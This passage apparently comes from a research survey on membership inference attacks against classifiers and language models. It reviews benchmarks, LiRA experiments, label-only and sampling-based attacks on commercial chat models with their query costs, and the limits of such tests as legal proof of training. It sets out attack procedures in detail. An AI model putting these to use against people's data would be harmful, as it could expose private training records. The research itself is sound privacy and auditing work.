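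*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler flaw. If two nearly identical copies of a rare document are both in the training set, deduplication removes one. If both are in the test set, both remain, because MIMIR compares test documents only with the training set. Members and non-members are therefore selected differently. The survey *SoK* (Meeus and colleagues, 2024) found that a classifier using only word counts reached an AUC of 0.86 on some splits.

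CheckMIABench avoids this by using the order of the training data. Developers shuffle the text before training, so the text used before any given step has the same distribution as the text used after it. Wang and colleagues took the Pythia models after 97,000 training steps, near the end of the first pass through the data. They used text from before that step as members and text from after it as non-members. They trained four kinds of blind classifier on these passages, and all had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

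They then ran six membership tests on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Every AUC was between 0.487 and 0.513, indistinguishable from guessing. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a true AUC of about 0.52. It rules out scores close to those on WikiMIA.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a matched benchmark for larger and newer models. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters whose developers published the data from every stage of training. The benchmark covers pre-training, a shorter middle stage on selected high-quality data, and post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Members and non-members are matched in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. A classifier using only word counts to tell them apart had an average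 AUC of 0.50.

The table compares the three benchmarks. The OLMo-Detect figures are averages over four model sizes.

| Test | MIMIR (Pythia 12B, whole Pile) | CheckMIABench (Pythia 2.8B) | OLMo-Detect, pre-training text | OLMo-Detect, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Zlib | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Neighbour | 0.51 | – | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
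| Min-K%++ | – | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| ReCaLL | – | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| CAMIA | – | – | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Shi and colleagues tried 15 tests that don't use labelled examples of members and non-members. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, had the highest average, 0.68. The best of the three tests that learn from such examples also reached 0.68, but fell to 0.61 on kinds of text it hadn't trained on.

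The pre-training scores are a little higher than in the other two benchmarks, perhaps partly because of how the non-members were chosen. Shi and colleagues kept only non-members with less than 20% of their 13-grams in the training data, a milder form of the filter that Duan and colleagues warned about. Passages with matching word counts may still differ in other ways.

The higher averages across all stages come mostly from school mathematics problems. The eight most effective tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of these problems, and 0.90 on a version with worked solutions. The same tests averaged 0.50 on scientific papers and 0.57 on web pages about mathematics. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the difference. The GSM8K members occurred six times on average in the training data, but so did the posts from a question-and-answer site, where the AUC was 0.61.

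ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.10 on these problems, which means that it ranked non-members above members about 90% of the time. The problems have such a rigid format that a prefix of similar problems serves as a worked example and makes the members easier to predict. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.90, but someone testing a model with secret training data would have no way of knowing that the scores needed to be reversed.

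CAMIA's published results look much better than its 0.54 on OLMo's pre-training text. Brave reports that CAMIA raised the TPR from 20% to 32% at an FPR of 1%, using scientific papers from MIMIR and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Even the 20% is surprising, because Duan and colleagues tested the same model on the same kind of text and got AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.53 with unfiltered non-members. Brave's comparison probably used one of MIMIR's filtered versions.

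A mismatch between members and non-members can raise or lower a test's score. When Shi and colleagues replaced their matched members with random ones, the loss test's AUC on web mathematics rose by 0.29 and the zlib test's fell by 0.31. A poor benchmark can therefore rank the tests wrongly, as well as make them all look too strong.

### LiRA on language models

These weak results could mean that the tests are poor or that the models reveal very little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They used LiRA, which compares the target model's loss on a record with the losses of reference models trained with and without that record. They pre-trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. Their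 largest training sets had 50 million examples, while earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000.

Each attack used 128 reference models. In a trial on a 140-million-parameter model, doubling this to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computation would probably not have helped much. RMIA, the test designed for attackers with few reference models, was less effective here.

For the main experiment they trained each model once through its data, with 20 tokens of text for every parameter. This follows a well-known rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The results were:

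| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, so the models retain some trace of individual passages. But even an attacker with 128 reference models and access to the same pool of data scored below 0.7.

Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results across the sizes, because the amount of text grew in step with the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs may partly explain the uneven pattern. Another of their results supports this. The 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.683 here but only 0.573 after one pass in a separate experiment with a different learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Because two versions of the same model differed by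 0.11, it is hard to draw conclusions from a gap of 0.15 between models of different sizes.

The pattern was much clearer when every model trained on the same 8.3 million examples, with larger models consistently easier to attack over 16 runs at each size. A larger model has more capacity to fit the details of a fixed amount of text. In practice, developers also train larger models on more text, which has the opposite effect.

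Membership tests worked much better when models trained on the same data more than once. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data. When the researchers instead trained it twice on half the data, which kept the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

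Individual verdicts can also be unreliable even when the average is stable. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same roughly 500,000 examples, changing only the random seed that sets the training order. The average AUC was steady at about 0.75. But at an FPR of 2%, the verdicts on 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the copies. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct "member" verdicts were partly luck, because they concerned passages of this kind.

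### Why one pass leaves so little trace

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, usually with only one or a few passes over each passage. In the Pythia models, one pass through the training data takes roughly 100,000 updates. A passage that occurs once directly affects only one of these updates, and all the later ones can overwrite its effect. The model also can't fit every detail of so much text, so most of what lowers its loss on one passage has to be useful for others too.

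Duan and colleagues ran the tests on the Pythia models at different stages of training, each time using members from the most recent 100 steps. For most of the models, the tests were near chance at the start, improved quickly over the next few thousand steps and then slowly got worse. The researchers attribute this to the model overfitting early in training, when it has seen little text for its size, and generalising better as it sees more. In another set of models, the AUC rose steadily with each additional pass over the training data.

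Hayes and colleagues found that passages the model read late in training tended to be easier to detect, although passage length complicated the pattern.

Another reason is that parts of the non-members often appear in the training data. In the Pile, on average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in a Wikipedia non-member also occur in the training data, as do 41% of those in a non-member medical paper. Quotations, standard phrases and facts repeated across articles contribute to this overlap. A better attack can't fully remove this difficulty, because such a passage is a non-member under the rules of the membership game even though parts of it are in the training data.

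The same rules cause problems when a passage has been slightly edited. When Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each member, the loss test flagged none of the edited passages as members, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. Replacing 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning had a milder effect, but the tests still flagged fewer of these passages than of ordinary non-members. Someone worried about a leaked business plan would care about a paraphrase almost as much as the original, and these tests would usually miss the paraphrase.

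Weak signals can add up over many passages. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership tests work on language models, but only when the tester can pool multiple documents. That helps a publisher with a large archive much more than a person with one letter to test.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as a company's emails. It removes several of the conditions that protect pre-training data from membership tests. The dataset is small, the developer may train on it several times, and it comes last in training. If the original model is public, an attacker can also use it as a reference model that was never trained on the new data. Duan and colleagues note that many of the earlier successful membership tests on language models involved more than ten passes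 through the data.

Even so, membership tests don't always detect fine-tuning data. In the OLMo 2 models, the most effective tests had an average AUC of 0.59 to 0.62 on the conversations and instructions used to teach the model to answer, about the same as the 0.62 on ordinary web pages from pre-training. On data from a later step, in which the model learns to prefer one answer over another, they scored 0.50. The mathematics problems were again the exception, at 0.74 to 0.90. Developers of general-purpose models use large and varied datasets for post-training, so the risk is probably higher for a company that trains repeatedly on a few thousand documents of its own.

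A correct verdict on a fine-tuned model may also reveal little about whether the model memorised the sensitive part of a record. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on text in which labels marked the private details, then scored each token separately using reference models. The score for a whole passage was only weakly related to the scores for its private tokens. In the passages with the highest scores, the models had mostly memorised ordinary words. An auditor who scores only whole passages could therefore focus on the wrong records and miss one in which the model has memorised just a phone number.

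### The largest models

The models in these controlled comparisons are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest had about 1 billion parameters in Hayes and colleagues' study, 7 billion in CheckMIABench, 12 billion in MIMIR and 32 billion in OLMo-Detect. Outsiders can't repeat the comparisons on a leading commercial model because they don't have its training data, the order in which the data was used or the versions saved during training. Most commercial interfaces also don't return log-probabilities for text the user supplies, so the tests in this section can't be run directly.

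Some researchers have turned to tests that need only generated text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that one such test worked less well on newer OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o, than on older ones. Without the training data, though, it is hard to tell whether a model reveals little about its training text or was never trained on the text in question.

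Model size is only a limited guide to how well these tests work. Across Shi and colleagues' tests, the average AUC rose from 0.56 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to 0.60 at 13 billion, and then only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Results can also differ between models of the same size. On the GSM8K problems, the five best tests averaged 0.87 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 0.97 on the OLMo 3 model of that size. A frontier model could be harder or easier to test than any of these, depending on how much text it was trained on and how many times it was trained on each part. Its developer could find out with the method behind CheckMIABench, which needs only a version of the model saved partway through its first pass over the training data and a record of the data used by then.

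## Can membership be tested when only labels or text come back?

Even when a model returns only a label or text, someone who can send many queries can estimate the probabilities behind it. With a classifier, they measure how much they must alter the record before the label changes. With a language model, they ask for the next words many times and count how often each continuation appears. On classifiers, this works about as well as older tests that use scores. Some published results on commercial language models look strong, but they come from benchmarks that split members from non-members by date.

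### How far is a record from the decision boundary?

Yeom and colleagues' crudest test, which calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly, needs only labels. If half of the candidates are members, it is right with probability

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on unseen data) / 2

With the 8-point gap in the earlier example, that is 54%. To do better, the questioner needs to estimate the model's confidence in its label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) does this using the labels the model gives to altered copies of the record.

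The hospital's logistic regression shows why this can work. Its label changes from "will help" to "won't help" where the weighted sum of the measurements, plus the constant, equals zero. For the man in the example, this sum was 3.48. His distance from the boundary, in the space of the ten measurements, is 3.48 divided by the length of the weight vector, so if that length is 2, the distance is 1.74. Every patient's sum is divided by the same length, so ranking patients by distance gives the same order as ranking them by the model's score. In a deep network the boundary is curved and the relationship is only approximate, but members still tend to lie further from the boundary than non-members.

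Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried three ways of measuring this. The one that needs the fewest queries, three to nine per record, makes ordinary alterations to a photograph, such as rotating it a few degrees or shifting it one or two pixels. The attacker notes which copies the target still classifies correctly and passes the list to a small classifier trained on a shadow model's outputs.

The most accurate method searches for the point on the model's decision boundary closest to the photograph. It starts from a random image that the model puts in a different class, then moves along the boundary towards the photograph, using the label at each trial point to stay near the boundary. The final distance to the photograph is the membership score. With about 2,500 queries per record, which cost about 25 cents at the prices the researchers quote, this method matched the best attack that used the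 model's full list of probabilities.

The third method adds random noise to many copies of the record and counts how often the label stays the same. With fewer than 300 queries, it did better than the other two. It also works on tables, where the attacker can flip yes/no entries at random, though Choquette-Choo and colleagues used 10,000 queries per record for these.

The table gives the share of correct verdicts when half of the candidates were members. The label-only column reports the boundary search on images and the noise method on tabular data.

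| Data | Correctly classified = member | Attack using scores | Attack using labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

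The label-only attacks lose at most four points, so withholding the scores does little to hinder an attacker with enough queries. Combining the boundary search with shifted copies raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 89.2%, but took about 12,500 queries per record.

However, these models were easy to attack. The 83.5% in the first column implies that the CIFAR-100 model was 67 points more accurate on its training photographs than on others. The score-based attacks in the comparison were also older and, unlike LiRA, didn't adjust for each record's difficulty. The label-only attacks also raised many false alarms. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks caught nearly all members, so 88% accuracy means an FPR of about 24%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 4% of the flagged records would be members.

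Better accuracy doesn't always protect a model from these attacks. Developers often train on shifted copies of each photograph to reduce overfitting. In one experiment, this raised accuracy on unseen photographs from 50% to 59% and weakened the boundary search. But it strengthened the attack that used shifted copies, because the model had trained on those copies too.

### Label-only tests with fewer queries

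Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found in *Chameleon* that existing label-only attacks were ineffective at low false positive rates. Their own attack requires inserting records into the training data, which someone who can only query the model can't do. Later attacks avoid this requirement by judging each record against its own standard, as LiRA does.

In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) reduce the test to a single query. To test a photograph of a cat, the attacker first trains several models on similar data that doesn't include it. The attacker uses some of these models to find small pixel changes that make "cat" less likely, and increases the changes until the other models' confidence in "cat" falls below a chosen level. The attacker then sends the altered photograph to the target. If the target still answers "cat", the attacker calls the photograph a member, because the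 changes were just large enough to fool models that never trained on the photograph.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, 96.2% of the photographs this test flagged were members, at a setting where it caught at least 1% of members. The best earlier attack reached 71.4%, using about 6,000 queries per photograph. If half the photographs tested were members, as is usual, the 96.2% would fall to about 20% in a pool where only 1% were members. *You Only Query Once* also describes a one-query attack, but according to Peng and colleagues, it can't be adjusted to raise fewer false alarms by missing more members, and it fails when the false-positive rate must be low.

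Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, still measure distance, but in only one direction. They blend the photograph step by step into a plain white image and count the steps before the label changes. Suppose the label stays the same for 22 of 30 steps on the target, but for an average of 14 steps, with a standard deviation of 4, on shadow models that never trained on the photograph. The target is then two standard deviations above the average, higher than about 98% of such models would be. This is the offline version of LiRA with a count of steps in place of the loss.

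The test takes 5 to 30 queries per photograph. In some trials, its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was more than ten times that of any earlier label-only attack. But the attacker must first use about 20,000 queries to label the data for the shadow models, as many as the boundary search would need for eight photographs, so the saving in queries matters mainly to someone with many records to test.

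*LoMime* (2026) uses queries to train a copy of the target model, then runs the membership test on the copy. On shopping, location and hospital records, making the copy took about as many queries as testing 1% of the training records directly on the target. The test's accuracy on the copy was within one point of its accuracy on the target.

### Estimating a word's probability from samples

A language model that returns only text returns one random draw at a time. To estimate how likely the model thought a word was, a tester can send the same opening M times and count how often that word comes next. If the word's probability is p, it appears p × M times on average, so the tester needs about 1/p samples to expect to see it even once. The chance of seeing it at all is 1 − (1 − p)^M:

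| Probability of the true word | Chance of seeing it in 10 samples | Chance of seeing it in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% |

This is a problem for membership tests because much of their evidence comes from surprising words. In the earlier Min-K% example, training raised the probability of two such words from 0.01 to 0.05. Even at 0.05, a tester who drew ten samples would have a 60% chance of missing any given one of them. If the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, some words will never appear.

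### Comparing whole continuations

One way to use samples is to give the model the first part of a passage, have it write the rest many times, and compare the results with the true ending. A test called SaMIA makes this comparison by averaging the overlap in words or short runs of words across all the samples.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* describes a similar test. The tester gives the model the first half of the passage and generates 50 to 100 continuations. Each continuation is scored by its coverage, which is the share of the true ending that it reproduces in runs of at least a set length. For example, if the minimum is four words and a continuation reproduces one run of six words and another of four from a 40-word ending, its coverage is 10/40, or 0.25. The tester can then keep the highest coverage, on the reasoning that a model is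 unlikely to reproduce a long stretch of text it never saw.

On open models, the researchers could compare N-gram coverage, which uses only text, with tests that use the model's probabilities. On Pythia models and text from the Pile, coverage had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54 and the loss test 0.54 to 0.56. Coverage did almost as well as the loss test, but both were barely better than chance. On data used for fine-tuning, coverage reached 0.72 to 0.85 and the loss test 0.77 to 0.92. The non-members there came from instruction datasets that the developers had considered but left out, so these higher scores may partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than membership.

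Testing with whole continuations wastes much of the information in the samples. If the model would get each of ten consecutive words right half the time, only about one continuation in a thousand reproduces all ten. After the first wrong word, the model is also continuing its own text instead of the passage, so its later words are less relevant to the test.

### Testing one word at a time

Yi and Li avoid this drift with a test called SimMIA. It gives the model the true text up to each word and samples only the next word, so a wrong guess doesn't affect later ones. When they sampled whole continuations instead, the AUC on short WikiMIA passages fell from 0.70 to 0.56.

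SimMIA also gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. A separate language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the words are, with 1 for identical words. The score for a position is the average of (cosine + 1)/2 over the samples. The test computes this score twice, with and without known non-member text in front of the passage, and averages the ratio of the two scores across positions. SimMIA adapts this comparison from the ReCaLL test, which uses real log-probabilities.

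PETAL, one of the tests that Yi and Li compare with theirs, uses a substitute model instead of repeated sampling. The tester takes an open model with visible probabilities and measures how similar its generated token is to the true one at each position. The tester then fits a regression that predicts the true token's log-probability from that similarity, applies it to the target's output, and averages the estimated log-probabilities as in the loss test. On short WikiMIA passages, PETAL's average AUC was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.65 from the real loss. The estimates depend on the assumption that the two models behave alike, and the tester has to know how the target splits text into tokens, which many providers don't disclose.

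Any score the interface returns is still useful. On GPT-4.1-mini, SimMIA's AUC was 0.85 with text alone, 0.87 when it also used the model's tokens, and 0.94 with the log-probabilities of the generated tokens.

### WPMIA in detail

The word-level probability membership inference attack (WPMIA), which Niu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, also samples one word at a time, but it tries to reconstruct the passage's log-probability. It works as follows:

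1. For each word in the passage, give the model everything before it and ask for the next word M times.
2. Give each sampled word a weight between 0 and 1 according to how similar it is to the true word, and average the weights.
3. Take the logarithm of each average, and average these logarithms over the whole passage.
4. Repeat all of this with known non-members placed before the passage, and again with known members.
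5. Compare the three results.

The estimate in step 2 for a true word w, given the sampled words w₁ … w_M, is

p̂(w) = (1/M) × Σⱼ exp((cos(w, wⱼ) − 1) / τ)

An exact match has a cosine of 1 and so a weight of 1. The setting τ controls how quickly the weight falls for other words. With τ = 0.2, a word with a cosine of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.37, and one with a cosine of 0.3 gets 0.03. SimMIA's scoring would give the second word 0.65, so it separates good guesses from bad ones much less sharply.

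Suppose the true word is "physician" and, of ten sampled words, four are "doctor", with a cosine similarity to "physician" of 0.8, and the other six have a similarity of 0.3. Counting only exact matches would give a probability of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. The method adds 10⁻⁸ to every estimate to avoid this, but the logarithm would then be −18.4, and this one word could dominate the passage's average. Smoothing counts each "doctor" as 0.37 of a match and each of the other words as 0.03, so the estimate is (4 × 0.37 + 6 × 0.03)/10, or about 0.17, and its logarithm is −1.8.

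The smoothed number is no longer a probability, since "doctor" and "physician" can both receive credit for the same sample. It also rises when a model predicts the right kind of word, which the model may have learned to do from other texts. Smoothing still helped in a comparison on the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, where the average AUC was 0.85 with this smoothing, 0.81 with plain similarity and 0.79 with exact matches.

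Step 5 combines the averages from the three contexts:

score = (LLₙ − LLₘ) / LL₀

Here LL₀ is the average log-probability of the passage alone, LLₙ is its average when it follows non-member text, and LLₘ is its average when it follows member text. If these are −2.0, −2.3 and −1.9, the score is −0.4/−2.0, or 0.2. A higher score counts as stronger evidence of membership.

Most of the test's power comes from these added texts. On short WikiMIA passages, the passage alone gave an AUC of 0.59. Adding non-members in front raised it to 0.75, and using members as well raised it to 0.85. Niu and colleagues think this happens because training makes a model's predictions for members respond differently to the two kinds of context.

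The dates of the texts could produce the same pattern. In WikiMIA the members are old Wikipedia passages and the non-members are new ones, and the texts placed in front of them are split the same way. Even for a model trained on none of these texts, seven passages about recent events would probably make a passage about 2015 less expected than seven passages about 2015 would, so LLₙ would be lower than LLₘ and the score would be positive. For a passage about recent events, the order would reverse. The score could therefore separate old text from new even if it contained no information about membership.

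Other results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. When Niu and colleagues used correctly labelled members and non-members from GitHub instead of Wikipedia, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.57. It fell to 0.49 when they swapped three of the seven texts in each group. Synthetic texts, which an outside tester could make without knowing any members, gave an AUC of 0.75. Yi and Li found that SimMIA's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.78 when the non-members placed before the tested passage closely resembled it.

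### The cost of testing one record

WPMIA needs a sample for every word, in each of three contexts, M times over:

queries = 3 × M × number of words

A passage of 32 words therefore takes 3 × 10 × 32 = 960 queries with M = 10, and 9,600 with M = 100. If the interface returned log-probabilities for the user's own text, the test would need only three queries, one for each context.

On short WikiMIA passages, taking more samples raised the average AUC over five repetitions from 0.68 with M = 10 to 0.81 with M = 50 and 0.84 with M = 100, with little gain after about 70. Niu and colleagues used M = 100 on open models but only 10 on commercial ones, to limit the cost.

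Even so, testing 226 short passages took about 240,000 requests per model. This cost $267 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Haiku and $78 for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, or about 35 cents to $1.20 per passage. With 32 requests running at once, each passage took 1.5 to 4 minutes. A 500-word page would need 15,000 requests with M = 10 and 150,000 with M = 100. At GPT-5-Chat's average price per request, those would cost about $17 and $170, and probably more, because each request would also contain more of the page.

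### Results on commercial models

Yi and Li and Niu and colleagues both tested commercial models on WikiMIA-25, a benchmark that Yi and Li built. Its presumed members describe events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members describe events added between March and September 2025. Both studies used small samples of passages about 32 words long. The table shows AUCs:

| Test | GPT-5-Chat | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude-4.5-Haiku |
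|---|---|---|---|
| SaMIA | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| PETAL | 0.78 | 0.67 | – |
| SimMIA, run by Yi and Li | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| SimMIA, run by Niu and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| WPMIA | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

At a false positive rate of 5%, WPMIA flagged 67% of the presumed members on GPT-5-Chat, 37% on Gemini and 22% on Claude. A version of SimMIA that counts only exact matches flagged slightly more on GPT-5-Chat, at 73%, so the smoothing doesn't help everywhere.

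The two runs of SimMIA on Claude differ by 0.26 in AUC. With about 113 members and 113 non-members, the standard error of an AUC near 0.66 is roughly 0.04, so chance in the choice of passages is unlikely to explain the gap. The texts placed in front may explain some of it, since Yi and Li found that choosing them at random made the results more variable. A ranking of the three models by how much they leak would depend on which study was used.

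The nine-year gap between members and non-members is a bigger problem, because we can't tell from these scores how much the tests detect training and how much they detect the age of the text. Running a word-count classifier on WikiMIA-25, as Das, Zhang and Tramèr did on the original WikiMIA, would give a first indication. The members are also only presumed to be members, because none of the three companies has published its training data.

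Results on MIMIR are inconclusive. WPMIA's average AUC was 0.71 to 0.73, slightly below the ordinary loss test's 0.72 to 0.74, but on one of MIMIR's filtered versions. On the unfiltered version, the loss test is close to guessing. WPMIA estimates the same kind of signal from samples, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better on matched text.

Commercial chat models answer requests instead of simply continuing text, so both studies instructed the models to return only the next word. The samples show how a model responds to that instruction, and the word frequencies in them may differ from the probabilities it learned in pre-training.

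### Do newer models resist these tests?

The N-gram coverage study reports that newer OpenAI models are harder to test and suggests that privacy protections are improving. Its evidence comes from a benchmark designed to reduce the problem with dates. The members are Wikipedia summaries as they stood at the end of 2016, and the non-members are versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later. On a second benchmark, which splits different articles by date, the same test gave the opposite result:

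| Model | Old and new versions of the same articles | Different articles, split by date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (three versions) | 0.58–0.64 | 0.65–0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The first column is more reliable because it compares texts on the same topics, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Two of the three GPT-3.5 versions scored 0.58 and 0.59, barely above GPT-4 Turbo. The newer models' training data also runs to late 2023, compared with 2021 for GPT-3.5, so they may have trained on later versions of the same summaries. Those versions would share more wording with the non-members, making the test harder for reasons unrelated to privacy. The comparison stops at GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

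### Asking questions about a record

*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests for knowledge of a record's contents instead of its wording. GPT-4 turns each record into four multiple-choice questions, such as how many chapters a certain manga has, which the target then answers. If the target gets at least two right, the record is classed as a member. This takes four queries per record, compared with hundreds for WPMIA.

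The average AUC was 0.87 across six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The members and non-members came from the same datasets, all newer than the models' original training data, so this result doesn't depend on a difference in dates. But the researchers had fine-tuned every model on the members, and they didn't test pre-training data. They trained most of the open models on the data 100 times, and one 200 times. Membership tests are much easier after that much repetition.

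The threshold of two correct answers is also low. With four options per question, a model that guesses at random gets at least two of the four questions right 26% of the time. More questions or a higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, but wouldn't help with facts that appear in several places. A model can learn a film's rating or a manga's country of origin from many websites, so for pre-training data a correct answer may show only that the model knows the fact.

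## What would prove that a model was trained on a particular work?

A novelist who suspects a company trained a model on her book could run a membership test, and a suspicious score might justify hiring a lawyer or asking the company for its records. To convince a judge, she would also have to show that the test would probably have given a different result if the model had never seen the book. Nobody outside the company can show this with an ordinary membership test on a commercial model. She would have much better evidence if she had hidden a random string in the text before publishing it, or if the model reproduced a long passage word for word.

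### The missing comparison

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) use the term *training data proof* for evidence that would convince a third party that a model was trained on a particular work. They imagine a developer who has collected a training set that includes the work and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The claimant has to reject the hypothesis that the developer removed it. The relevant false positive rate is the chance that the test would flag the work anyway, taken over all the models the developer might have trained without it.

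LiRA estimates its false positive rate for a small classifier by training many copies without the record. Outsiders can't do that for a large commercial model, because its data and training procedure are secret and retraining it would cost too much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can bound the rate, and that a better membership test wouldn't help.

Even in a US civil case, where a claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, a judge needs some idea of the test's false positive rate. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model trained on a particular book, and the test flags 20% of the books that a model trained on. If it also flags 1% of other books, a positive result raises the probability to 95%. If it flags 15% of other books, the probability rises only to 57%, and if it flags 20%, the probability stays at 50%.

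### Substitutes for the missing model

Claimants can't obtain models trained without the work, so they usually run the test on other texts that the model never saw and count the false alarms. This doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly flag the work itself. Suppose the test treats a low loss as evidence of training, and half of all models trained without a certain essay would still give it a low loss, while every comparison essay always gets a high one. The test would raise no false alarms on the comparison essays, but its false positive rate on the essay in question would be 50%. The comparison texts are informative only if the claimant's text could just as easily have been any one of them.

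**Texts published later** are safe non-members, but they bring back the problem with benchmarks that split texts by date, where a test can detect differences in date instead of membership. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Dataset Inference* that the Min-K% test separated older Wikipedia passages from newer ones with an AUC of 0.7 even when the model had trained on neither.

A claimant can make the suspected members and the comparison texts more alike by choosing texts published just before and just after the training data cutoff. In an example that Zhang and colleagues discuss, researchers compared scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff with papers from the month after, and simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues object that this works only for texts published near the cutoff. The developer may also have collected papers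 from that source much earlier, in which case none of the suspected members would be in the data. Cutoffs can also be inexact. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its training data may include some later material.

These objections are mostly reasons the test would miss members. If some supposed non-members were in the training data, their losses would tend to be lower, which would make the claimant's text look less unusual, so a positive result could still carry some weight. However, other websites may have quoted or discussed the earlier papers before the cutoff, which they couldn't have done with the later ones.

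**Unpublished drafts.** Maini and colleagues suggest comparing a published text with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues reply that a finished text usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure. Their stronger objection is that publishing a text changes what people write elsewhere on the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability. The comparison would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the books.

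That objection is much weaker for an obscure blog post than for a famous novel, because few people will have quoted the post. An author can also address the difference in quality by finishing two versions and tossing a coin to decide which to publish. This is close to planting a random string, a method whose false positive rate can be calculated.

### Records that resemble the work

A test may also flag a text that merely resembles something in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, studied this with image classifiers in a mock trial. An auditor gives the judge a list of photographs that a test flagged and evidence that the test rarely flags non-members. The accused company then looks for similar photographs that its model was not trained on, and asks the judge to run the test on those.

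In one trial, LiRA wrongly flagged 0.011% of ordinary non-members. For the unseen photographs most similar to the flagged ones, the rate was roughly 1.1%, about 100 times higher. At about the same threshold, LiRA flagged only 0.57% of the actual members, so an unseen photograph that closely resembled a flagged one was about twice as likely as a randomly chosen member to be flagged.

Rezaei and Liu also altered unseen photographs to bring the model's internal representation of them closer to that of a flagged photograph. On another classifier, this raised LiRA's false positive rate from 0.03% to about 11%. The natural photographs are harder to dismiss than the altered ones, which a judge might reject as artificial.

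They compare the problem to DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the chance of a coincidental match within the relevant population, because genetic variants are more common in some groups than others. They recommend using membership tests to guide an investigation, not as proof that a model trained on one exact record. Their classifiers were small and heavily overfitted, so the percentages don't apply to language models.

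For a written work, how much this problem matters depends on the claim. If an author claims that a company copied a particular file from her website, an identical copy on another site could produce a false alarm. If she claims only that the company trained on her text, wherever it came from, that copy would support her. Long quotations in reviews would support neither claim, unless she is complaining about the quoted passages themselves. Duan and colleagues found that such overlap is common in the Pile.

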